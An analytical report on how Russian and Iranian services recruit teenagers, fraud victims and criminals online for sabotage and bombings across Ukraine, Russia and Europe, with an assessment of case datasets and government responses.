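On 14 February, a bomb in Mykolaiv killed a 42-year-old woman and three servicemen and injured seven other people. The woman was delivering the bomb in a bag that she believed contained money. New Lines Magazine reports that she had left her baby at a nearby hostel, so she evidently expected to return. The SSU arrested four teenagers, aged 14 to 17, who had allegedly built the device and given it to her.

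In Kamianets-Podilskyi, a 17-year-old student built a bomb, and a local drug user was recruited to take it to the enlistment office. According to the SSU, the drug user realised that he might die and booked a delivery service instead. The explosion killed the courier, who had no part in the plot, and injured eight people. The SSU (2026) announced that in July 2026 a court sentenced one man to life in prison and another to 15 years for the attack.

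The SSU says the handlers killed their recruits to get rid of witnesses, but it is more likely that they needed somebody to bring the bomb close to its target and did not care whether that person survived. A carrier who knew the plan might have put the bag down and run. The SSU's explanation doesn't fit the evidence very well, because in three of the attacks the people who had built the bombs survived, and they knew more than the carriers. The SSU says it found proof on their phones that they had been in touch with Russian services.

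The fifth case is harder to interpret. Two friends aged 15 and 17 were carrying a bomb towards the railway station in Ivano-Frankivsk when it exploded, killing the older boy and badly injuring the younger. They knew it was a bomb because they had helped to build it. *Russia Recruits Ukrainian Children for Sabotage*, from the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), describes the explosion as premature, which would make it an accident. The SSU says the handler set it off deliberately and, at the same moment, detonated a second bomb in a flat the boys had rented with his money. Two simultaneous explosions would make an accident unlikely, but the handler would have given up his attack on the station, and it is not clear what he would have gained.

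Other carriers survived. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes a 15-year-old girl in Chernihiv who was to take a thermos into a police station, unaware that her handlers planned to detonate the bomb inside it while she was there. Ukrainian officers swapped the bomb for a dummy. The Irish Times' *How Russia recruits Ukrainians to attack their own country* (2025) describes a man who posed as a Ukrainian soldier, courted a woman in the Odesa region online and said he wanted to marry her. He then asked her to deliver a box containing a bomb to the address of a police station, telling her it was a present for his grandmother.

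### Romance and the killing of soldiers

Handlers have also used romance to recruit people to kill knowingly. By late 2026 Ukrainian police were investigating the fatal poisoning of 23 soldiers, which they believed Russia had ordered. Radio Svoboda reports that the suspects include seven girls under 18.

The youngest was a 14-year-old girl who, police say, drugged a 27-year-old soldier in a rented flat in Rivne in January 2026 and killed him during a video call with her handler. The handler had written to the soldier using her name and photograph, and had told her to wear make-up to look older. She thought she was helping a Russian man she had met on Telegram, who had promised to get her to occupied territory. Police also suspect her of burning a military car two months earlier for $1,000 that she never received. Her case has gone to court, but there is no verdict yet.

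Viktor Luhovyi, a senior police investigator, said recruiters sometimes spend months building an attachment, in an interview summarised in *Russians exploit teenagers’ emotional vulnerability to involve them in crimes* (Myrnyi, 2026). One recruiter promised a girl a family life together in Russia. Another told a girl that the soldier she was to poison was a traitor. Luhovyi said police had evidence that the suspects understood what they were doing, though some deny guilt. If he is right, the recruiters lied to these girls about their own identities and why the men should die, but not about the killing itself, which puts the girls in a very different position from the woman in Mykolaiv.

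### Arson and sabotage convictions in Russia

In Russia, sabotage began largely as protest. ACLED recorded a wave of arson attacks on military enlistment offices in 2022. The attacks peaked when people feared mobilisation and again when the government announced it. Some arsonists opposed the war, and others may have wanted to burn their own draft papers. From 2023 saboteurs turned to relay cabinets, the trackside boxes that control railway signals. Hundreds of these cabinets stand in isolated places, so attackers can escape more easily.

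Signs of online recruitment appeared in February 2023, when three men accused of railway sabotage in the Sverdlovsk region told investigators they were following orders from "Ukrainian radicals". ACLED concludes that Ukraine was the first to recruit local people for sabotage and that Russia copied the method. This may be true of the fighting between the two countries. But the GRU was apparently already using young Latvians, found on Telegram, before the full-scale invasion, so it is doubtful that Russia learned the method from Ukraine.

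Russian courts handed down eight sabotage verdicts between 2012 and 2021 and 300 between February 2022 and autumn 2026. The annual number rose from 20 in 2023 to 101 in 2025, and reached 105 in the first nine months of 2026. These figures come from The Insider's *Number of sabotage convictions in Russia up more than 100-fold* (2026), which reports a study by the human rights project Pervy Otdel and the research group Parubets Analytics. The study found data on 423 convicted people. Prison terms are known for 304 of them, of whom 222 received ten years or more.

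The increase reflects changes in the law as well as a rise in sabotage. In 2023 Russia raised the maximum sentence for the main sabotage offence from 15 years to 20, and in 2025 it lowered the age of criminal responsibility for sabotage from 16 to 14. The verdicts also do not distinguish people who were paid from people who acted on their beliefs. Several anti-war groups claim responsibility for attacks in Russia, and Ukraine's services carry out some of the most ambitious ones.

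In October 2026 the FSB announced that courts in 17 regions had sentenced 39 people aged 15 to 30 to between 10 and 26 years. Kommersant (2026) reports the FSB's claim that Ukrainian services used Telegram groups offering quick money to recruit them to burn aircraft, transport infrastructure and communications equipment. Afterwards the handlers either blocked them or paid much less than promised. Vlad's account is almost the same, except for the names of the two countries.

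Some of the attacks are well established. In September 2024 two 16-year-olds burned an Mi-8 military helicopter at an airfield near Omsk, about 2,250 kilometres from Moscow. A military court found that they had acted on Ukrainian orders and sentenced one to seven years, according to The Moscow Times' *Siberian Military Court Jails Teenagers for Setting Fire to Helicopter* (2026). The helicopter certainly burned, but it is much harder for outsiders to judge who ordered the attack.

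Russian courts hear terrorism and sabotage cases behind closed doors (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *Over 150 minors convicted of terrorism and sabotage in Russia*, 2025), and the names of most people convicted of sabotage are secret. The Insider knows of only one case that was dropped. Confessions are hard to assess in such a system, especially since the Crocus City Hall gunmen appeared in court with visible injuries. Even a defendant who has not been mistreated may prefer to say that a stranger paid or tricked him rather than admit that he opposes the war. The FSB also benefits if domestic opposition looks like the work of a foreign service.

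Another possibility is that the handler works for the FSB. Mediazona's *Teenage saboteurs* (2026) counted at least 240 minors arrested since the invasion and says that the online requests to set fires generally come from Ukrainian "or even Russian" intelligence agencies. The jobs often look like insurance fraud. In The Insider's *Russia reports doubling in terrorism cases against minors*, human rights advocates blame entrapment for a rise in official figures from 88 teenagers to 196 in the first half of 2026. Russia's Security Council, which published the figures, blamed online recruitment. Without open trials, outsiders cannot tell how many cases each explanation accounts for.

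According to The Insider, the human rights organisation Memorial also says that investigators bring unjustified terrorism charges to get around the age limits for prosecution. The youngest child in Mediazona's count was 11, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia has detained at least 240 minors in terrorism and sabotage cases* (2026). ACLED, which relies on more than Russian court verdicts, also records people in Russia whom pro-Ukrainian actors paid or deceived, which suggests that Russia has not simply made up the Ukrainian recruitment. Still, FSB announcements are weaker evidence of who hired someone than of whether that person was punished.

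### Arson by telephone fraud

In late December 2024 people across Russia tried to set fire to cash machines, bank branches and police vehicles. ACLED recorded more than 50 incidents, including 23 attacks on banks and cash machines and 11 on police vehicles. Most of the perpetrators were older people whom strangers had deceived by phone or online.

Recruiters were already working by phone and online in 2023, when they had a part in around half of the about 40 arson attacks on enlistment offices between May and December. Some offered a reward. Others first swindled people out of their savings, which gave the caller leverage over them. CEPA describes a Russian claim from 2023 that callers had posed as police officers or creditors to get elderly people to commit arson.

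These perpetrators did not share the caller's cause, and many did not expect to be paid. Some had already lost money to the people instructing them. Elderly fraud victims are very unlikely to commit arson, so the authorities had little chance of spotting these attackers beforehand. The results were still poor, because damaging a cash machine makes no difference to a war and people who attack banks in daylight on a stranger's instructions are easy to catch.

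Callers also used threats. ACLED reports that one teenager killed himself after somebody had blackmailed him into committing sabotage for a week.

Russian officials blame Ukraine for the calls. The attacks on police vehicles and enlistment offices suggest a political purpose in at least some cases, but criminals who had already robbed their victims could equally have been behind the attacks on banks. ACLED notes several arrests inside Russia of people associated with Ukrainian online recruiters, and suggests that a Russian drone strike on the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in September 2025 may have been aimed at recruiters' offices. Neither the arrests nor the strike establishes that a Ukrainian state service ran the December wave.

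### Iran and hired teenagers

Iran's alleged method in Israel closely resembles Russia's. In October 2024 the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, said that a man from Ramat Gan had met an Iranian handler on social media and started by spraying graffiti and putting up posters. It said he then burned cars and agreed to kill someone, but police arrested him before he did so. In April 2025 an Israeli court sentenced a businessman in his seventies to ten years in prison for his contacts with Iranian intelligence. His case was more traditional, because he had twice been smuggled into Iran to meet his handlers.

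Officials say Iran often works through criminal groups in Europe. The best known is Foxtrot, a Swedish network whose members advertise shootings and bombings in chat groups, where teenagers take the jobs. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Foxtrot in March 2025 and said the network had organised an attack on the Israeli embassy in Stockholm for Iran. Tehran rejects such accusations. In June 2026 a London court heard that a Swedish gang used by the Iranian regime had hired a Norwegian teenager to murder someone in Britain, Warrell and Miller report.

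A state that uses a gang gets recruiters who already know how to find violent teenagers and have their own reasons to keep quiet, but it loses some control because the gang chooses the perpetrator. ICCT hypothesizes that Russia may have passed some of its Scandinavian operations to Iran, which could then have used Foxtrot. That would explain why ICCT found so few Russian-linked attacks in Scandinavia, but ICCT cites no attack that Russia arranged this way.

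A group calling itself Ashab al-Yamin, which Warrell and Miller describe as backed by Iran, has claimed antisemitic attacks in several European countries. One was an arson attack on ambulances belonging to Hatzola, a Jewish-run service in north London. Police charged three people aged 17, 19 and 20 over that attack. Unlike Russia's services, Ashab al-Yamin claims its attacks publicly, even when local teenagers carry them out.

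### Pay, fear, deception and belief

Money was the most common motive. About 80 percent of the minors in a Ukrainian analysis cited by Radio Svoboda worked for pay. A prosecutor told IWPR that only one of the 24 children under investigation in the Kharkiv region in one year had expressed pro-Russian views. Paid recruits lit fires, took photographs, and built and planted bombs. Some cheated, as the boys in Chernihiv did, and some would not risk their own lives. The man in Kamianets-Podilskyi was willing to take part in a bombing but not to carry the bomb himself.

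Handlers mostly used fear on people they had already recruited in some other way. A 15-year-old known as D began by posting a job advertisement for about $10 and then painted graffiti insulting President Zelensky. His handler later offered him $240 to burn electrical equipment at a railway station and threatened to harm D's father if D refused. D said he did it because he was frightened for his father. Ukrainian prosecutors list payment, blackmail and threats as the main reasons minors take part, according to InternetUA's *Спецслужби Росії завербували 365 неповнолітніх українців* (2026).

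Of these motives, only belief has led people to knowingly accept their own deaths, as some Islamic State recruits did. It also led some Russians to burn enlistment offices without payment or instructions. But Russian handlers recruiting in Ukraine could find very few people who shared their cause, and the war had alienated many Ukrainians who once sympathised with Russia.

Recruiters used deception to get people to do things they would probably have refused to do for any fee. It worked best when the task was simple, such as carrying a bag, and when someone else who knew the truth had built the bomb. In December 2024 a 15-year-old girl in Kharkiv, whom IWPR calls M, turned down a paid arson job. Her recruiter then asked her to help catch a corrupt policeman. She left a package by a police station, believing it held a listening device, and the bomb inside narrowly missed four people.

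## What the case counts of 2025 and 2026 show about the recruits

A single court file can't show how typical a recruit was, but by late 2025 researchers had gathered enough cases of Russian-linked sabotage in Europe to describe the people who carried it out as a group. Their figures contradict much of the popular picture of a lone amateur who answers an advertisement on Telegram, does one job without knowing whom it serves, and goes to prison. The figures are much less useful for estimating how many people a handler has to approach to get one attack.

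### How researchers built the counts

ICCT and the policy institute GLOBSEC compiled the larger of the two main datasets. Their first report, *Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus*, appeared in September 2025 and focused on the perpetrators. It listed 110 incidents between 1 January 2022 and 31 July 2025, and 131 people who took part in them. The researchers left out drones in NATO airspace and damage to undersea cables. About a quarter of the incidents involved arson or explosives, according to Daly's *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*, an article for a Ukrainian government-backed outlet.

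An update in February 2026 raised the totals to 151 incidents and 172 people. ICCT counts an incident only if a completed investigation or other evidence lets it "confidently" hold Moscow responsible, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026).

Bart Schuurman, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, built his dataset around people instead of incidents. *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025) covered 127 agents in a first version of the dataset. *Russia's low-level agents*, published in May 2026, covers 145, all from 2022 to 2025. He used ordinary statistics to describe who they were and what they did, and social network analysis, which maps people and their known contacts, to describe how they were organised. The network analysis can show, for example, whether the members of two cells knew each other or only shared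 a handler. His cases probably overlap heavily with ICCT's, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate samples would be.

RUSI's January 2026 study of payments draws on a workshop in Warsaw, where police, academics, journalists and policy experts compared cases, and on interviews with companies that trace cryptocurrency. It contains no case count. RUSI doesn't attribute views to individual participants, so it is often unclear how many cases a statement is based on.

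Other researchers' totals range from 52 to more than 800, mainly because the researchers count different things. *White Paper on Russian Acts of Sabotage and Subversion* (Bryjka, Dyner and Kozioł, 2026) compares four of these totals, including those from the Washington think tank CSIS and the US Helsinki Commission, a government body. The highest total comes from the risk firm Dragonfly, which includes any incident "potentially linked to Russia", according to *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026).

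| Count | Period | Incidents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | January 2022 to March 2025 | 52 | Attacks with at least three credible sources for Russian involvement, including cut cables and electronic attacks |
| Leiden University | 2022 to 2024 | 63 | Mostly sabotage (36) and vandalism (10), with some influence operations and assassinations |
| US Helsinki Commission | From February 2022 to 2024 | 150 | Also election interference, information manipulation and the use of migrants |
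| ICCT and GLOBSEC | January 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | Incidents confidently attributed to Russia, without drones or sea cables |
| Dragonfly | February 2022 to August 2026 | More than 800 | Possible links to Russia, including drone, ship and cyber incidents |

The Helsinki Commission and ICCT counted almost the same number of cases, but more than a third of the commission's cases were information manipulation and election interference. Bryjka and colleagues, who had material from several Polish security agencies, think a complete database is impossible because governments won't disclose or exchange everything they know.

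### Who took part

About 95 percent of the 172 people in the updated dataset had no formal affiliation with a Russian intelligence service. ICCT found intelligence operatives in only one case, and people with some tie to the services in nine more. In Dragonfly's looser count, Russian officers carried out 64 percent of recorded incidents before 2022, but less than 10 percent since 2024. These figures cover the people who acted in Europe. Including handlers in Russia, whom European police can seldom arrest, would change the proportions considerably.

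ICCT sorts the recruits into five types: young people, settled members of a diaspora, criminals and others from violent or extremist circles, believers, and travellers. One person can fit more than one type. Dylan Earl, who organised the Leyton fire, was young, a criminal and, in ICCT's view, a believer.

The largest group is people with roots in a former Soviet state who live elsewhere in Europe, most often Ukrainians who fled the war. Most were in their thirties, forties or fifties, and many were unemployed, in debt or doing manual work. Schuurman's typical agent is also a man in his mid-thirties, and Ukrainians, Russians, Moldovans and Bulgarians are overrepresented among his cases. The teenagers in the best-known trials are therefore unusual. Eleven of ICCT's 172 recruits (6 percent) were under 18, and another 14 were between 18 and 21. The share of minors is far below the SSU's figure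 for Ukraine, though the SSU may count recruits differently.

Some participants in RUSI's workshop thought that Russia deliberately hires Ukrainians so that their arrests will turn Poles and others against refugees. Moscow would probably welcome that effect, but the case counts can't show that Russia intends it, because a handler who only wanted Russian speakers in need of money would also recruit many Ukrainians.

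The 44 recruits with criminal records had committed offences ranging from petty crime to murder. Twelve belonged to football hooligan groups, and ten had links to far-right extremism. In several cases, men whom Russia had convicted or was seeking disappeared from its wanted lists and turned up in Europe as saboteurs. Yaroslav Mikhailov, the suspected handler in the parcel plot, has a similar history.

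Only 26 people (15 percent) had a clear pro-Kremlin stance. One was Dieter S., who had fought with a Russian-backed militia in eastern Ukraine about ten years earlier and had stayed in touch with his former commander. He and two others planned attacks on NATO bases and railways in Germany. The 15 percent figure may be slightly too high if the judge was right about Earl.

Over half of the 131 people in the first report knew exactly whom they were working for, according to Daly. Several agents detained by NATO countries said they had not known, but defendants have a reason to say so. Some recruits probably were unwitting, though they seem to be a minority. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, concluded in November 2026 that some recruits may not even know what is in the packages they carry, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage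 in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026).

### How much money explains

ICCT calls financial gain the most important motive and says that, with one exception, even recruits who sympathised with the Kremlin were motivated by payment. It also says that nearly all of these sympathisers acted out of conviction and that most were "still willing to accept payment". These statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who accepts a fee but would have acted without one is not acting for the money. It is safer to say that almost everyone expected pay and that most had no other visible motive.

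A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI that money was the main driver in about 95 percent of recruitment cases in Poland. This is only one man's estimate, but it fits ICCT's findings. ICCT's own 95 percent figure is a different measure, the share of recruits without a formal tie to a Russian service.

The believers were paid relatively well, often several thousand euros, perhaps because they were prepared to carry out more ambitious attacks. Some Moldovans took jobs for as little as $58. One participant in the RUSI workshop said that Ukrainians are often offered about a tenth as much as recruits in Western Europe. If that is right, handlers set pay according to how poor the recruit is as well as how much damage they want done.

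The known payments were simple. In a case attributed to the GRU, three saboteurs each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency from the same broker, which let analysts connect the three. Laken Pavan, a Canadian teenager, received about $600 in Bitcoin for reconnaissance in Poland in 2024, apparently from an FSB handler, and had to travel from Denmark to Poland to turn it into cash. RUSI concluded that Russia puts speed and ease ahead of its agents' security. However, investigators usually identify a handler's accounts only after making arrests, so the payments have helped more in reconstructing plots than in stopping them.

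### Groups, travel and repeated use

Roughly 90 percent of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person, often in larger groups. About half did not live in the country they attacked, but travelled there for the job and left straight afterwards. *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) reports that over a quarter of the agents it studied worked in more than one country and more than a third took part in several operations.

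In September 2025, police in Serbia arrested 11 Serbs who had travelled around Europe in changing combinations. ICCT links the group to green paint on Jewish sites in Paris, skeletons at the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin and pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris. A twelfth Serb had reportedly trained them for the work at home. The group is therefore a poor example of remote recruitment, and ICCT's dataset contains other poor examples. The dataset covers people who acted for Russia however they came to do so, so its totals do not measure what a handler can achieve with strangers and a messaging app.

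Schuurman called his subjects "disposable agents" in December 2025, but the figures on repeated use led him to call them "low-level agents" five months later. In January, the intelligence scholar Kevin Riehle had objected in The Moscow Times to the word "disposable", arguing that it distracts attention from recruits whom nobody has identified yet and who are moving on to more complex tasks. Neither dataset can include unidentified recruits, so the data can't confirm or refute his argument.

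The figure of "more than a third" could be too high or too low. Recruits who do several jobs give the police more chances to catch them, and investigators who search their phones may then find evidence of the other jobs, which would inflate the share. But early arrests also stop some recruits who would have done more jobs, which would lower it.

Schuurman's finding that the networks are hierarchical and compartmentalised calls for similar caution, because network analysis can only include known contacts. If investigators missed some contacts between cells, the networks will look more compartmentalised than they were.

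### How recruits were first contacted

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many recruits were first contacted by a stranger online and how many came in through a friend, a relative or a prison contact. That count would be the most useful figure for understanding remote recruitment, and the available descriptions only partly substitute for it.

*Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025), a summary of the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report, says that recruitment was mainly online, especially on Telegram, but also came through friends and family. Daly's summary of the same report emphasises family and friendship ties, and notes that the women involved were often the partners of men who already worked for Russia. The update to the report says that friends played a "crucial role" in recruiting young people, and also mentions recruitment through prisons.

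ICDS's *Hired Hands of Hybrid War* (2025), an account of a seminar at an Estonian security institute, states that Telegram accounts for "the vast majority of recruitment online". That claim doesn't show how much recruitment happens online rather than through other routes.

Counting would also be difficult because the result depends on whether one counts incidents or people. Earl found Wagner on Telegram, but most of the men below him came in through somebody they knew. Counting incidents would probably make Leyton a case of online recruitment, while counting people would show mostly recruitment through personal contacts. Since about nine in ten recruits acted with others, this problem must come up often. The pattern also suggests how a handler abroad can get a whole team through one willing contact who brings in the rest, though the handler then depends on that contact's judgement.

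### How often the attacks succeeded

The first ICCT and GLOBSEC report classed 89 of its 110 incidents as carried out and 21 as foiled, a success rate of 81 percent. The researchers warned that the real number of foiled plots was probably "significantly higher", because intelligence services do not always disclose them. If the services foiled three times as many plots as became public, the total foiled would be 63 and the success rate would be 59 percent (89 of 152).

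Three is only an illustration, and the correction could also go the other way, because the count may be missing successful attacks. Police at first thought the Leyton fire was an ordinary one, and other fires that Russia paid for may still be recorded as accidents or insurance fraud.

Even 59 percent is far higher than the 11 percent for Islamic State's remote plots. Undisclosed foiled plots alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because European services would have to have foiled about 720 Russian plots, 34 times the public number, to lower the rate to 11 percent. The difference in the recruits' tasks matters more. ICCT counts an incident as carried out whether somebody bombed a railway or threw paint at a monument, although throwing paint is much easier. Most of Islamic State's recruits were trying to kill people. The two percentages therefore don't establish that Russia is better at directing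 strangers, and a fair comparison would need a separate rate for Russia's bombings and assassinations.

The five recent cases that ICCT describes in most detail suggest that such a rate would be much lower. The Serbs completed their vandalism, and a man in Paris put pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe, but these were easy jobs. The more dangerous ones killed nobody. The authorities foiled a plan to burn down a courier company's building in Bucharest with incendiary parcels, and French police arrested four men suspected of plotting to kill the Russian dissident Vladimir Osechkin. In eastern Poland, saboteurs blew up a railway track but failed to derail a train. An earlier plot to assassinate Armin Papperger, the head of the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, also failed after American and German intelligence discovered it. ICCT chose the five recent cases because they were notable,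 so they are not a representative sample.

Whether an attack was completed is also an imperfect measure of what it achieved. Participants in RUSI's workshop stressed that unsuccessful attacks still frighten people, take up police time and reveal weaknesses in security. Small acts can also reach a large audience. After two Moldovans painted dozens of Stars of David around Paris, more than a thousand Russian-linked bots spread the pictures online. These effects are real, but if failed attacks also count as successes, it is hard to say what would count as a Russian failure.

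A stricter test is whether the sabotage changed European governments' policy. IISS concluded that it had not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine. European defence spending rose by about 12 percent in both 2024 and 2025, presumably the opposite of what Moscow wanted.

As with Islamic State's plots, these rates all exclude people who ignored an offer, or who took an advance and did nothing. A real recruit who broke off contact, as OCCRP's invented "Valeri Ivanov" did, would appear in neither dataset. The number of attacks per offer is the most important missing figure for anyone who wants to know how readily strangers will commit crimes for an unknown correspondent. It matters less to the handler than the total number of attacks, because sending offers costs almost nothing.

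### Whom the counts miss

Most of the recruits researchers know about were caught by police, and some countries catch far more of them than others. Cole reports that Dragonfly counted 89 arrests for 100 incidents in the Baltic states between January 2022 and August 2026. Germany, France and Britain together made 69 arrests for 210 incidents. Finland and Bulgaria made none, although each had 24 incidents. Part of the gap comes from the type of incident, since drone, ship and cyber incidents have not led to arrests, but countries also differ in how actively they pursue suspects.

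RUSI found that countries on NATO's eastern flank blame Russia more often, faster and more explicitly than many in Western Europe. Recruits who worked in the east are therefore probably overrepresented in the counts. This could exaggerate the share of Russian speakers and Poland's position as the most frequent target, with 31 of ICCT's 151 incidents. It is unlikely to explain Poland's position entirely, because Poland is also the main route for aid to Ukraine.

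ICCT's dataset also appears to be missing perpetrators. It lists 172 for 151 incidents, little more than one each, although nearly all of them acted with others. Some took part in several incidents, which explains part of the discrepancy, but many accomplices have probably never been identified. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, while ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Many of the 320 may have nothing to do with Russia, but German police rarely find out who was responsible.

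The people who escaped were probably more careful or more skilled than those who were caught, and travellers who left the country immediately are harder to find than residents. Recruits may therefore be somewhat more competent than the known cases suggest. IISS, which counted attacks as well as people, still considers unskilled, mass-recruited proxies by far the largest group. It also describes a smaller group of semi-skilled proxies, a growing number of whom use explosive devices, and a third group of Russian officers who attack high-priority targets.

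Attribution also takes time. The February 2026 update added 41 incidents to the dataset, but only 12 of them took place in the second half of 2025 or early 2026. The other 29 had happened earlier (one in 2023, 20 in 2024 and eight in early 2025) and became known late, often because an investigation had finished or new evidence had emerged. This delay has misled some readers of the update. The Insider's *Number of Russia-linked hybrid attacks in Europe has increased sharply since mid-2025* reported 41 new incidents "in the last five months alone" and concluded that the campaign had accelerated.

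The corrected figures average fewer than two incidents a month (12 in about seven months), compared with just over three a month in the period that the first report covered. Researchers will go on finding cases from the most recent months, though, so inferring a slowdown would be no safer than The Insider's conclusion. ICCT's statement that the campaign "has not abated" is justified if it means that attacks continued, but 12 incidents can't establish that they continued at the same pace.

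IISS's figures measure the trend better because they compare consecutive 12-month periods. They show a 16 percent rise in sabotage in the year to September 2026, while Russia's external operations as a whole fell. IISS had expanded its dataset, so these figures should not be compared with those in its 2025 study, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026). Dragonfly reports a 62 percent increase for the first eight months of 2026, but more than a third of its incidents involve stray military drones from the war in Ukraine, which required no recruits.

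## How governments responded and how the sabotage campaign changed, 2025 to 2026

By IISS's count, sabotage in Europe increased in the year to September 2026, although governments had already been trying to make it harder. They jailed the people they caught, created new offences, warned the public and closed Russian consulates. European police can seldom arrest anyone beyond the perpetrators and local intermediaries, so most of these measures affect those people, and a handler in Russia loses little when a court jails his recruit.

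### Sentences, new offences and warnings

Prison sentences vary widely. Dylan Earl received 17 years, while Daniil Bardadim, who was a minor when he set the IKEA fire, received a little over three. Suspects in the attempted arson at a Lithuanian factory that supplies Ukraine's army face up to 15 years, according to Euromaidan Press' *Lithuania exposes GRU sabotage network that targeted factories in four NATO countries*. By October 2024, courts had convicted 16 members of a network that Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) uncovered in 2023, apparently the one around Lublin, according to the agency's *Komunikat dotyczący działalności dywersyjnej FR* (2024).

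Prison stops recruits from working again, which is useful because many agents take part in several operations, but it is less likely to deter new recruits. The men who burned the Leyton warehouse did not know that the job was for Russia, so they could not have weighed the extra punishment for a terrorist connection. Ukraine punishes sabotage severely, with a life sentence in one bombing case, yet the SSU counted about 800 crimes commissioned by Russia in 2025, more than half of its total since 2023. The sentences may have prevented some crimes, but they did not stop the recruiting.

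New offences let police act earlier. Since May 2025 it has been a crime in the Netherlands to pass sensitive information to a foreign government, even if it is not a state secret, or to carry out other harmful acts on that government's behalf. The maximum sentence is eight years, or 12 in the most serious cases. The law covers the small jobs that recruits are given before more serious ones, such as photographing a port for a stranger, which may previously have been legal. Britain's National Security Act does something similar, and Jake Reeves pleaded guilty under it to agreeing to take money from a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors still have to link a suspect to a foreign state, which is often the hardest part of these cases.

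Public warnings are meant to make people suspicious before they accept a job. In September 2025 German security agencies began a campaign telling people not to become disposable agents. Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD) warns that Russian services offer money for information in Telegram groups that advertise jobs, trade drugs or spread pro-Russian propaganda. It says people who answer will probably later face pressure to commit sabotage.

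A warning can help an unwitting recruit, but more than half of the people in ICCT's first report knew exactly whom they were working for. Warnings do not always work on unwitting recruits either. Ukrainian prosecutors said the boys who burned railway equipment near Chernihiv had heard repeated warnings about Russian recruiters.

Giving people an easy way to report an offer looks more promising. In 2025 ABW opened a Telegram chatbot where people can report offers of sabotage or reconnaissance work in Polish, English, Ukrainian or Russian. The uneasy woman in Vilnius whose package led police to Bardadim could report her concerns only because her sister knew a former law enforcement officer. With a chatbot, she could have reported them directly.

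Police can also watch the recruiting channels or answer the advertisements. Such undercover work did the most to stop Islamic State's American plots, and reporters have repeatedly shown that Russian-linked recruiters will talk to invented candidates. Much less is publicly known about how often European police do this. LRT (2026) reports that Lithuanian military intelligence found a recruiter on Telegram offering money to distribute leaflets with the slogan "Vilnius is ours". When the candidate asked for the printing costs in advance, the recruiter refused.

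### Telegram, payments and consulates

Removing recruiters from Telegram is meant to prevent first contact between handlers and recruits. United24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports that after OCCRP published its test of Privet Bot in 2024, Telegram blocked the Grey Zone channel and several smaller ones that promoted the account, but only in some EU countries. Slidstvo.Info quotes a Telegram spokesperson, Remi Vaughn, as saying the company "routinely removed" attempts to recruit saboteurs.

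In July 2026 the independent outlet Vot Tak reported that more than 20 million advertisements with concealed offers of sabotage had appeared in Telegram job chats since the start of the year. Many of the accounts that posted them were deleted within days. If Telegram deleted them, that may have made little difference, because recruiters replaced the accounts faster than it could remove them. Vot Tak also found about 1.9 million messages that advertised easy money or offered to buy Telegram accounts, all listing the same profile as the contact. Removing a shared contact might disrupt more recruiting than removing thousands of the accounts that advertise it.

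Payment tracing targets the link between the handler and the recruit's wallet. RUSI found that it has so far mostly helped investigators reconstruct plots after an arrest. It could do more if it identified a broker who pays many recruits, because police or sanctions could then interrupt several jobs at once. But the sums are small, and handlers often don't pay what they promised. If they pay nothing, there is no payment to trace.

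Governments have also punished Russia directly. Poland closed the Russian consulates in Poznań, Kraków and Gdańsk between November 2024 and November 2025 in response to sabotage. The closures make sense as a penalty, and they remove bases for intelligence officers under diplomatic cover, but they offer little protection against further attacks because they don't stop handlers in Russia from recruiting people on Telegram. The expulsions of 2022 had already pushed the Russian services towards that method.

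### Poland's report on professional networks

In May 2026 ABW published its first public report since 2014. The agency said it had seen a "professionalisation" of Russian sabotage in 2024 and 2025. In 2023, according to ABW, Russian services still relied mainly on "one-off agents" recruited online. They then relied more on complex cells built on organised crime networks, and preferred people with experience as soldiers, militiamen or Wagner mercenaries. ABW added that Russia had stepped up training in weapons and explosives on its own territory, mostly for foreigners.

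*Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, presents this as a move away from cheap recruits, but ABW's wording is weaker. The same report describes, in the present tense, how Russian services use messaging apps to find people who want easy money, then pay them in cryptocurrency. ABW is describing an addition to online hiring more than a replacement for it.

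The contrast with 2023 also seems overstated. The Lublin network, active that year, had at least 16 members and did a series of jobs for the same handler, so "one-off" is a poor description of it. Criminals were also involved early, as the Leyton and Vilnius cases show. The change may be that a Russian service can now hand a job to an existing criminal group, instead of hiring one criminal and leaving him to recruit his friends.

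Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) opened six espionage investigations in 2022, 13 in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. The 69 opened in 2024 and 2025 equal the total for 1991 to 2023. ABW treats the increase as evidence both that the threat has grown and that the agency is effective. Extra resources could also explain it, because ABW received more money and reopened ten field offices in July 2024. The cases include traditional spies as well as hired saboteurs, and the figures don't separate professional cells from one-off agents, so they can't show whether the use of either has changed.

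The cases ABW lists give the claim mixed support. In August 2025 prosecutors indicted six suspected members of an organised criminal group over sabotage in Poland, which fits the claim. In November 2024 officers arrested one Belarusian suspected of trying to set fire to a building in Gdańsk, which looks like the older pattern.

### The railway explosions in Poland

The most serious attack in Poland in 2025 came in mid-November, on a railway line used for deliveries to Ukraine. Explosions and other damage to the line affected two trains, one carrying passengers, but nobody was hurt. Prime Minister Donald Tusk called it an "unprecedented act of sabotage". The government raised the terrorism alert for the railways to the third of four levels and closed Russia's consulate in Gdańsk.

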